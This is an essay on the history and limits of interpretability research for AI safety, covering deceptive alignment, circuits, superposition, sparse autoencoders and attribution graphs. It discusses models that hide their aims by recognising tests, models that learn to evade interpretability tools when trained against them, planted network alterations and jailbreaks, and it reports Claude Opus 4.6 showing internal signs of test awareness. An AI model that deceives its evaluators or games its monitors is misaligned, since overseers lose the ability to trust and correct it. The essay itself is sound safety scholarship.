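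## Why did AI safety researchers take up interpretability?

Most AI safety researchers who took up interpretability wanted to know whether a model had the aims its developers intended, rather than to help a loan officer or a doctor use it. They doubted that they could learn a model's aims from its behaviour.

### The argument for looking inside

Suppose a laboratory gives a new model 1,000 chances to lie or cheat, and it behaves well every time. The model may have the intended aims, or it may have other aims and behave well because it has worked out that the laboratory is testing it and would retrain it if it misbehaved. Safety researchers call the second case deceptive alignment. The model would get a perfect score in either case, so the laboratory cannot tell from the score which is true.

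In terms of probability:

odds of hidden aims after testing = odds before × P(result | hidden aims) / P(result | intended aims)

As an example with invented figures, suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having hidden aims before any testing. If models with and without hidden aims always pass the laboratory's tests, the chance stays at 10 percent however many tests the laboratory adds. Suppose the laboratory can also read the model's activations, using a method that raises an alarm for 80 percent of models with hidden aims and 5 percent of those without. If there is no alarm, the chance of hidden aims falls to about 2 percent. If there is an alarm, it rises to 64 percent.

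The argument depends on how well a model recognises tests. If a model had hidden aims and revealed them in an average of one test per thousand, it would have a 37 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so a perfect score would be some evidence of good aims. The worry therefore grows as models become more capable and better at recognising tests. The calculation also assumes a known success rate for the alarm, which is hard to measure without real examples of models with hidden aims.

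Checking real decisions would have exposed the disguised classifiers that Slack and colleagues built. The same check would not expose a model that waits for one good opportunity to do harm, because the model would have made no harmful decisions before then.

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, gave a reason to think that a model's internals are harder to fake than its behaviour. A model gets no feedback during training on how it represents its thoughts, so even one that deceives perfectly in its outputs may be easy to catch by examining its internals. If sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he wrote, he would have no clue how to hide a deceptive thought from them. A commenter replied that people examining a very capable AI might be more like five-year-olds reading an adult's mind, and the adult would have a fairly good idea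 of how to avoid them.

Nanda's reason applies only while developers keep the tool out of training. If they penalise a model whenever the tool detects deception, the model does get feedback, and it may learn to deceive in ways the tool misses.

### Olah's four uses

Christopher Olah had been thinking about interpretability and safety together for some years by then. He co-authored *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 and later led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) wrote up their conversations about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Hubinger warned that the post was his interpretation of Olah's views, though Olah thanked him for it in the comments.

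Olah listed four ways interpretability could help, in order of importance. The first was auditing, in which developers could check what a model had learned before releasing it and start again if they found something dangerous. His team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly altered a network, for instance so that it labelled any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then had to find the alteration using interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The game resembles the later experiment in which Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues hid misleading cues in training data. Both involve the difficult task of finding a fault without knowing what to look for.

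Second, developers who understood why their models worked could design them deliberately instead of by trial and error. Olah compared machine learning to bridge-building by people who had only ever piled up wood, and who might not worry about a bigger bridge until they saw a proper structural analysis. Third, developers could use interpretability to train models on how they reached their answers as well as on the answers themselves. Olah and his co-authors had already warned that a model might learn only to look right when examined with an interpretability tool.

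Olah called the last use microscope AI. People would train a model to make predictions, look inside it to see what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves, instead of building a system that acts in the world. The idea grew out of a 2015 essay in which he compared networks to telescopes, which are interesting mostly because they let people see the stars. He thought microscope AI was unlikely to compete with systems that act, and had more hope for the other three uses.

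Hubinger said the first use, auditing, would work as long as the model wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools. So in 2019 the main argument concerned models that had learned the wrong thing without any intent to deceive, which is close to the pneumonia model's problem with asthma. The post did not promise a solution for the harder case of deceptive models.

Olah was also unusual in believing that people could understand a large network completely. He imagined converting one into readable computer code that was faithful to the network, though perhaps as long as the Linux kernel. He expected networks to become harder to read as they grew beyond simple models, then easier as they acquired clearer concepts, and harder again once their concepts went beyond human ones. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image classifier, was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. This comparison of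 two vision models provides little evidence about networks whose concepts go beyond human ones.

### Nineteen arguments

In March 2022, Nanda collected 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. He included Olah's four uses, but listed "auditing for deception" separately from auditing in general. He thought it required understanding much less of a model, since researchers might find signs of deception by examining random parts. Other arguments were that interpretability could provide real examples of dangers that were still theoretical, help persuade sceptics to slow down, or let researchers stop a bad training run early.

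A small discussion group rated the 19 arguments in Nanda's post out of ten. The group gave its highest rating to the argument that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gave a misaligned answer. Auditing for deception came second and auditing a finished model third. Helping regulators came second to last, just above helping rival developers trust each other. Nanda called the ratings off-the-cuff, and he had written the post in one to three hours. Still, the list shows how far the aims of interpretability had moved, since none of the arguments involved explaining a decision to the person it affected. European lawmakers and courts were demanding such explanations in the same period.

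In a comment on the list, the safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that auditing would achieve much. He argued that a model that passes the audit would have been safe anyway, and that if the audit finds a model deadly, the laboratory will hold it back but a less careful competitor will release a similar one. He preferred using the tools during training to prevent deception, though Nanda expected this to break the tools. A year later, Shah added that he had understated the value of auditing, because competitors who know that a laboratory checks its models thoroughly may feel less need to race it.

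An audit can reveal what went wrong, which the developers and their competitors could then fix. Shah's first objection overlooks this because it treats an audit as having only two outcomes. But the audit would need tools that explain the fault. If a tool only detected hidden aims, the laboratory would have to guess at their cause, and retraining in the same way might well produce the same fault.

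### Two communities

Studying circuits was a new approach when Olah applied it to image classifiers, which researchers usually interpreted with saliency maps. At the time, computer vision dominated machine learning. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that at one leading conference in 2020, over three times as many papers referred to the main vision conference as to any of the main language conferences.

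Language researchers had taken a different approach since about 2016, looking for grammar and meaning inside networks. They studied individual units and attention weights, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as grammatical structure, from a network's activations. Their BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at language conferences. The field's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

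In 2021, after several members of Olah's group had moved to Anthropic, they switched from studying vision models to studying language models. Many other researchers made the same switch after OpenAI's GPT-3 showed what language models could do. These newcomers mostly did not notice that people already studying language models were pursuing similar goals with similar methods.

The newcomers to interpretability often came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. Many joined because of arguments that AI could end humanity. A training programme called MATS became a common route into the field from 2021. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their findings on blogs, chat servers and forums such as LessWrong, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing because they feared it would help people build more dangerous AI. Many established language researchers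 didn't know this community existed.

When AI safety researchers began publishing interpretability work at conferences, established researchers in the field complained. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said that one paper ignored about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". The complaints had merit, because the older researchers had learned from their mistakes. Some early probes had appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones, so their success proved nothing about the network. Probes can still mislead researchers. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a recent paper in which probes distinguished kinds of reasoning very accurately, but did so by detecting the format of the task.

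The boundary between the communities was mostly social. A popular guide that Nanda wrote in 2022 said that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, a technique that replaces some of a network's activations to see how its output changes. But he did not count the paper he credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four meanings of "mechanistic" in use:

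- research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network
- any research on a network's internals
- any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work
- all interpretability research, especially on language models

The newcomers did add to earlier work on attention heads, the components that move information between words. Earlier researchers had described what individual heads do, and Olah's colleagues explained how heads work together to continue a pattern. Given "ABABA", for example, the heads locate an earlier "A" and use the letter that followed it to predict "B". The newcomers also brought people, money and enthusiasm. Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community (Wiegreffe had taken part in the dispute over attention), but they credit the newer one with making interpretability popular.

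The two groups have since drawn closer, partly because established researchers adopted the fashionable label. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, non-profit safety groups, Harvard and MIT.

### What caused the shift

The failures of attribution methods clearly influenced the kind of interpretability that safety researchers chose. Olah has confirmed more than once that he called his work "mechanistic" to distinguish it from saliency maps. But the unreliability of saliency maps gave researchers no reason to start worrying about deceptive models. Language researchers had never depended on saliency maps as much, and mechanistic researchers later went back to using some gradient-based attribution.

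There is better evidence that worries about extinction influenced researchers. Nanda's list is explicitly about this risk, and Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, name safety and the ambition to reverse engineer networks completely as the two things that set mechanistic work apart. But people can find reasons for work they already want to do. Nanda was a full-time interpretability researcher when he compiled his arguments, and one of them was that nobody should need an argument for understanding a black box. Olah's motives were also mixed. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said the work was crying out for someone to answer "What in the wide world is going on inside these systems??"

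The rise of language models is harder to assess. Gupta and colleagues classified all 144 papers in the published proceedings of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology that several of them have helped to organise. They counted research on model internals as explainability, and found 5 explainability papers in 2021, then 4, 2, 3 and 2 in the next four years, and 13 in 2026. They attribute the 2026 increase to mechanistic methods.

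The number of explainability papers rose between 2021 and 2026, but their share of the workshop fell because the workshop grew faster. Explainability accounted for five of the eight papers in 2021 and four of eight in 2022. At the 2023 workshop, the first after ChatGPT's release, it accounted for only two of 28, as researchers turned to false statements, attacks and privacy. In 2026 it accounted for 13 of 41, about half its 2021 share. If language models caused the revival, they did so after a delay of about three years, and after first drawing researchers away from the subject.

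These are small numbers from one workshop. One of the researchers and two language models assigned the labels from titles and abstracts, and they did not always agree. The 2026 figure is 13 in the main table but 11 elsewhere in the paper. Gupta and colleagues compared the workshop with about 2,000 papers from four large natural language processing conferences and found a broadly similar mix of topics. But mechanistic researchers mostly avoided those conferences in favour of forums and general machine learning conferences. Some of the dip between 2023 and 2025 may therefore reflect where people published, and topic counts cannot show why researchers chose their topics.

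An earlier count, by Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) in *AI safety*, has a similar problem. They found that interpretability had contributed more than any other topic to the growth of AI safety research up to 2019, but they counted explainability papers of every kind as safety research. They also thought that near-term applications such as medicine and transport were behind most of the growth. Their figures mainly show how much of the first period's work safety researchers could build on. Juric, Sandic and Brcic doubted interpretability's long-term value, because a system could produce explanations that were plausible but harmfully wrong.

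Funding helps explain how large the field became. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work. One of these charities, Open Philanthropy, was inviting proposals on interpretability by November 2021. Hubinger's post appeared two years earlier, so the ideas came before at least this funding. Grants probably had more effect on who joined the field later, including established researchers who began to call their work mechanistic.

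Laboratories also strongly influenced what people studied. Olah worked at Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic, which 80,000 Hours described at the time as a new $100 million company. After Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, many similar papers followed. Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, noted that new teams had formed at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo Research, but that the safety organisations Redwood Research and Conjecture had partly turned to other work.

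Interpretability research was also unusually easy to start. Olah had predicted that it would attract researchers who lacked the computing power to train large models, and that they would find many easy discoveries left to make. He was right about its appeal. At ARENA, a training course for safety researchers, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. Nanda encouraged this interest. By the time he appeared on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, he had left Anthropic and was producing resources to help build the field.

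Most likely, a small group took up interpretability out of concern about human extinction, and the group then grew quickly because the work was accessible, well funded and interesting. The failure of saliency maps and the success of language models mostly determined which methods and models these researchers studied.

### Is it the right means?

None of these causes shows that safety researchers were right to choose interpretability. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argued that people who complain about black boxes usually want something else, such as a justified or non-discriminatory decision. In Krishnan's view, interpretability is one possible way to get that, and treating the lack of it as the problem itself makes people overlook other solutions.

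That is a fair criticism of much early work. ProPublica found the difference in COMPAS's error rates by counting outcomes, without looking inside the tool. Safety researchers have a partial answer, since they start from a reason why testing behaviour, the obvious alternative, might fail. But there are other alternatives, and a researcher who accepts Krishnan's point should compare interpretability with those too.

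Segerie made that comparison in 2023 and thought interpretability came out badly. For almost any safety goal, he argued, some other method would probably work better. He had several objections to using it to detect deception:

- A single feature is neither safe nor dangerous. A unit that responds to guns may only show that the model can recognise a gun.
- A deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. He quoted Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plans for what to do in a jungle.
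- The tools were far too weak. On a scale of eight levels that Hubinger had proposed, only the top two offered any help against deception, and Segerie put the field at level two.

He also feared that partial understanding would give people false confidence, and that insights into networks would help developers build more powerful ones. He wanted more work on preventing deception, on attacking models to expose their weaknesses, and on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before answering. He thought an AI of roughly human ability would probably have to plan anything complicated in words, which people could read. He gave this hypothesis about a 60 percent chance of being right.

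The objection about the cleaning robot is the most serious, because much better tools would not remove it. It lowers the 80 percent chance, used in the earlier calculation, that the alarm detects hidden aims. If the alarm worked only when a model was actively planning to deceive, its failure to go off during an ordinary conversation would be very weak evidence that the model had no hidden aims. Researchers would have to create situations in which the model had reason to consider deception, and a capable model might recognise those as tests.

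*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, responded to criticism that the tools were weak by arguing that networks should be much easier to understand than living things, and that biologists are not discouraged. This is a reason to keep trying, but it does not show that the tools will be ready in time. In a later comment on his list, Nanda stood by its basic point that interpretability can help in many ways, but was unsure how much researchers should work backwards from one specific, fragile plan rather than just do good science. He moved closer to the critics in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, where he rejected the idea that interpretability is the "one true path" to detecting deception. He now thought that neither internal nor behavioural methods would be highly reliable, and wanted to combine them.

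Segerie's preferred alternative also has a weakness, because a model does not have to write down everything that affects its behaviour. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes contained signs that it believed it was being tested when its written output did not.

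## How far did complete reverse engineering get?

Researchers explained a few small parts of networks in detail, and by 2024 they had extracted millions of features from a commercial language model, many of which people could understand. They never explained a whole language model, and in 2025 several teams found that the field's main tool performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks.

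### The Circuits programme

Olah's group at OpenAI set out the plan in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Most interpretability work tried to give a simple explanation of an entire network. The group proposed instead to study single neurons (a network's units) and even single weights, and to spend thousands of hours tracing how they connect. It made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of a network. A feature in this sense is a direction in the network's activations that stands for one concept, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Sometimes it is a single neuron, and sometimes a weighted combination of several. (In the work on loans and patients, "feature" meant an input variable.)
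2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can read the algorithm that a circuit carries out.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks. The group called this universality.

The best evidence for the first claim came from curve detectors, neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle. As the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one neuron's activation gradually fell and the neuron for the next angle became active. They also built a replacement circuit by setting its weights by hand, using only their understanding of the original, and it behaved much like the original. For the second claim, they showed how a car detector combines windows at the top of an image region with wheels at the bottom.

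"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) described its evidence for universality as anecdotal, since it consisted of a couple of simple features seen in several vision networks. The paper presented all three of its claims as deliberately speculative, and noted that one of Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells in 1839 had turned out to be badly wrong.

Olah and colleagues wanted to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making claims that an experiment could refute. By this standard, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. This is a much better test of correctness than asking people whether a heat map looks sensible, but each claim covers only a tiny part of a network. The group hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break down any claim about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits.

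Researchers already knew that neurons responding to several unrelated things were a serious obstacle to complete reverse engineering. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

### One circuit in a language model

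In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues tried the approach on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object.

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. Across 100,000 of these sentences, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The researchers measured the gap between the two names by the difference in their logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. A logit difference of d makes one word eᵈ times as likely as another. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

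To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only one later part of the model at a time. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had been passing on something important. Working backwards from the answer, they found this process:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared and record where.
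2. At the final "to", other heads pick up that signal and turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. The later heads, called name movers, therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, and some of the heads were unexpected. Two make the correct name less likely, perhaps because this limits the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong. Others were induction heads, which Olah's colleagues had found continuing patterns such as "ABABA". Here they help to mark the position of a repeated name, so knowing what a head does in one setting is not enough to know what it does in another.

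Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit in three ways. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. For a given set of heads, F is the average logit difference that remains after knocking out every head outside the set. Knocking out a head means replacing its output with its average over sentences with unrelated names.

The first test was faithfulness, in the narrow sense of whether the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model:

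|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The circuit therefore achieved 87 percent of the model's logit difference.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half the explanation. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either copy will do the job alone. The second test, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

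|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The circuit's 26 heads can be combined into about 67 million sets, too many to test. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when the researchers searched for sets that would make it large, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as big as the original logit difference. So the model had other ways of doing the task that the circuit did not contain.

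They had already seen one case of this. When they knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads did the copying instead. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, but it was evidently still incomplete.

The third test, minimality, checks for passengers. Each head v should make a difference in at least one situation, so for some set K this quantity should be large:

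|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed, although some changed the result by only about 1 percent of the original logit difference.

For comparison, the researchers built a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the two opposing heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but it did much worse on completeness when the researchers removed random sets or whole groups. Having several tests was valuable because anyone who tested only faithfulness would have preferred the poorer explanation.

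The circuit finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, which also suggested a way to make the model fail. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated Mary's name too, the model preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of John did not have this effect. The researchers had predicted the error from the mechanism, though they conceded that someone could have found it without knowing the mechanism.

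This work explained how a small model handles one kind of sentence, built from 15 templates, and it covered only attention heads. GPT-2 small also has MLP layers, which process each word's activations separately, and it cannot do the task without most of them. When the researchers looked briefly at the next larger GPT-2, some of the corresponding heads behaved differently. Researchers still use the same task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single word, which is easy to score.

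### Why neurons mix concepts

Attention heads were convenient units to study, but neurons in language models were harder to interpret than those in vision models because few had a single clear meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) investigated a possible reason, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. This can work if few features are active at once.

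Suppose a layer has two neurons but must represent three features: Arabic text, DNA sequences and cricket scores. It can assign them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic text | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequence | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cricket score | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero. If the input is Arabic text, the activations are 1 and 0. The totals are 1 for Arabic and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The negative totals become zero, so the layer gets the right value for all three features.

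If Arabic text and a DNA sequence occur together, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature comes out at half strength. If all three features occur together, the activations cancel out and the next layer detects nothing. But features may rarely occur together. If each is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. If each is present in half of all inputs, two or more occur together half the time, and including the third feature does far more harm than good.

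Elhage and colleagues found that training produces arrangements like this. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths x and then recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W compresses the list into fewer dimensions, Wᵀ expands it again, b is a set of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with five features and two dimensions kept only the two most important features when all five were common. When the features were rare enough, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

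In the example, the features are present but don't line up with the neurons. Neuron 1 reacts to Arabic, DNA and cricket, so anyone who examined it might conclude that it was meaningless. The experiments proved that this mismatch can happen, though Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

Their main motive was safety. They wanted confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone, and thought the most promising route was to list all its features. They expected even a safe model to have a feature for deception, since any model that understands the world needs to represent it. They hoped to show, for instance, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. A complete list could also reveal dangers that nobody had thought to look for. Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, later wrote that this plan, known as "enumerative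 safety", was the basis for many people's excitement about the next tool.

### Sparse autoencoders

That tool was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Other researchers were developing it at the same time, but the best-known early demonstration was *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a much larger model.

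Given activations x, the autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature i, and then uses the strengths to rebuild the activations:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the feature's direction, and training also sets the weights wᵢ and the constants b and cᵢ. In the 2024 version, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

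The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

The penalty pushes the autoencoder towards the original features. In the two-neuron example, a DNA sequence produces the activations −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary that contains the DNA direction can rebuild them with one feature at strength 1, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary whose directions run along the neurons needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of 1.37λ. The autoencoder can therefore find the DNA feature without labelled examples of DNA. This is its main appeal for safety, because nobody can supply labelled examples of a danger they have not imagined.

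Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on a language model with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons, and closely studied one dictionary of 4,096 features. One feature responded to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training text, but 81 percent of the text on which the feature was active and 98 percent of the text on which it was strongly active. No neuron responded as specifically to Arabic, and the closest matching neuron responded to a mixture of languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a nearly identical feature.

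The team had chosen that feature partly because it was easy to check. To judge typical ones, one member rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not guess what it stood for. The median feature scored 12, and features that scored above 8 seemed quite interpretable. Anthropic's model Claude also wrote descriptions of features and neurons, then used them to predict which words each would make more likely. Its predictions were right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

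These results were strong evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, at least in a very small model. To test whether this held in a larger model, the 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a given token (a word or part of a word).

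One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When Anthropic amplified the feature, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations. Other features responded to lying, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without lying itself.

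### How complete was the list?

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3 percent of the concepts. The true share was probably lower, because 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million active features, though some of the dead ones may represent very rare concepts.

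The dictionaries also left out part of the activations. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet missed up to 35 percent of the variance. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and kept 79 percent of the benefit that the neurons gave to the model's predictions. A dictionary of 131,072 features raised that to 94.5 percent, but they expected each further gain to require more features than the last. For enumerative safety, the missing part matters most, because it could contain a dangerous feature.

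It was also unclear whether a definite list of features existed. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary, single features split into several. A dictionary of 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a dictionary of 4,096 had three and one of 16,384 had many more. One large dictionary had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The team suspected that an ideal set of features underlay these dictionaries, but in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubted that such "true concepts" exist.

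### What the usual measures missed

Researchers could not score a dictionary against the true list of features, because nobody had that list. They mostly measured reconstruction error and sparsity (how few features are active), and tried to design autoencoders with less error at the same sparsity. Bricken and colleagues had looked hard for a single satisfactory measure of progress without finding one, and trusted human judgement more than any number. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a guide but had "little confidence that it is optimal".

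Average error is a poor measure of whether the autoencoder has kept the information somebody needs. If it failed completely on the one token in 100,000 where a model considers deceiving its user, the variance explained would fall from 65 percent to about 64.999 percent, a drop too small to notice.

Rewarding sparsity can also make a feature's description misleading. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for European cities and another for Paris. Both should be active when the text mentions Paris, but the sparsity penalty is lower if the Paris feature also covers "European city" and the general feature stays off. The general feature then has an exception missing from its description, a problem researchers call absorption. An auditor who relied on the general feature would miss Paris, even though the dictionary's sparsity score had improved. Barez and colleagues list absorption among the known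 failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start.

By 2025, newer sparse autoencoders had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. A group that had tested them on practical tasks warned in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that this error may be a poor guide to whether an autoencoder is useful.

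### The comparisons with simpler methods

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious safety goals, they should already make possible something that was difficult without them. They picked a task that other people cared about, detecting harmful user requests to a chatbot.

The obvious alternative was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. The researchers trained both methods on 4,046 requests to a version of Google's Gemma 2 model and tested them on 3,850 requests of different kinds. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals, and the test included jailbreaks absent from training. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as one to repeat a dangerous-sounding text in capital letters.

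They expected the autoencoder to do well on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier that could use only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The results were the reverse:

| Classifier | Training requests | Unfamiliar requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | could not fit them | much worse |
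| About 20 autoencoder features | fitted them | distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations also did worse on unfamiliar requests, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes that used sparse autoencoders with simpler methods, under difficult conditions chosen because autoencoders seemed most likely to help there. The autoencoders gave no consistent advantage.

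A third comparison dealt with steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations, as Anthropic had done with the Golden Gate Bridge. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues from January 2025, tested how well different methods could make a model write about a chosen concept while still answering sensibly. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by training the model to write about it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive with either method.

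Marks thought the probing experiments tested the wrong thing. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts is not necessarily more reliable. He saw the results more as evidence about interpretability in general, and about researchers' poor choice of tasks, than about autoencoders. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts.

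Both points have some force. A probe also needs labelled examples, which are easy to collect for harmful requests but not for a hidden aim that nobody has seen, the case safety researchers worry about most. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding unknown dangers. It is evidence against the stronger hope that autoencoders would give a complete and crisp account of a model's concepts, because harmful intent is an important concept that a probe found easily.

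Sparse autoencoders did help with exploration. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues used them to discover that the harmful and harmless requests differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended with a bracket. They corrected this before running the comparison, which may have kept the linear probes from learning the same pattern. They thought they could probably have found the difference without autoencoders given more time, and Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler tools. Still, autoencoders are useful for suggesting hypotheses about unfamiliar data or puzzling behaviour, and the DeepMind team kept them for that purpose while giving further work on them a lower priority.

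### Attribution graphs

A list of a model's features does not explain how the model computes one from another. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers including Jack Lindsey returned to circuits in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a more readable substitute that computes the layers' outputs from sparse features. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt, with arrows showing how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

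In one test, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei describes how a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The Circuits researchers had called for this kind of prediction in 2020, and this one was tested in a far more capable model than GPT-2 small.

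By their own judgement, the researchers gained a satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a successful graph showed only part of the mechanism. The substitute made errors, which appeared in the graph as unexplained contributions. The method also took the model's attention as given, so it could not show why a head attended to one word and not another, which Wang and colleagues had worked out for Mary and John. Each graph covered only one prompt, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions of circuits, of which researchers had found a small number by hand.

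### Amodei's target for 2027

He was still optimistic. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He imagined a test like a medical scan that would check a model for tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks and many other problems. His own forecast was less ambitious than the company's goal. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He feared that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive before the scan was ready, as early as 2026 or 2027.

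Amodei did not specify which problems counted or what detection rate would be reliable, so it may be hard to say whether Anthropic has met the target. As of December 2026, up to a year remains, but the target looks distant. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it was unclear whether current mechanistic methods were suitable or sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. They also warned that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them could widen as models grow. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises work that should help with safety within 18 months, and this work does not require a complete account of any model.

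## Can interpretability detect misaligned behaviour in current models?

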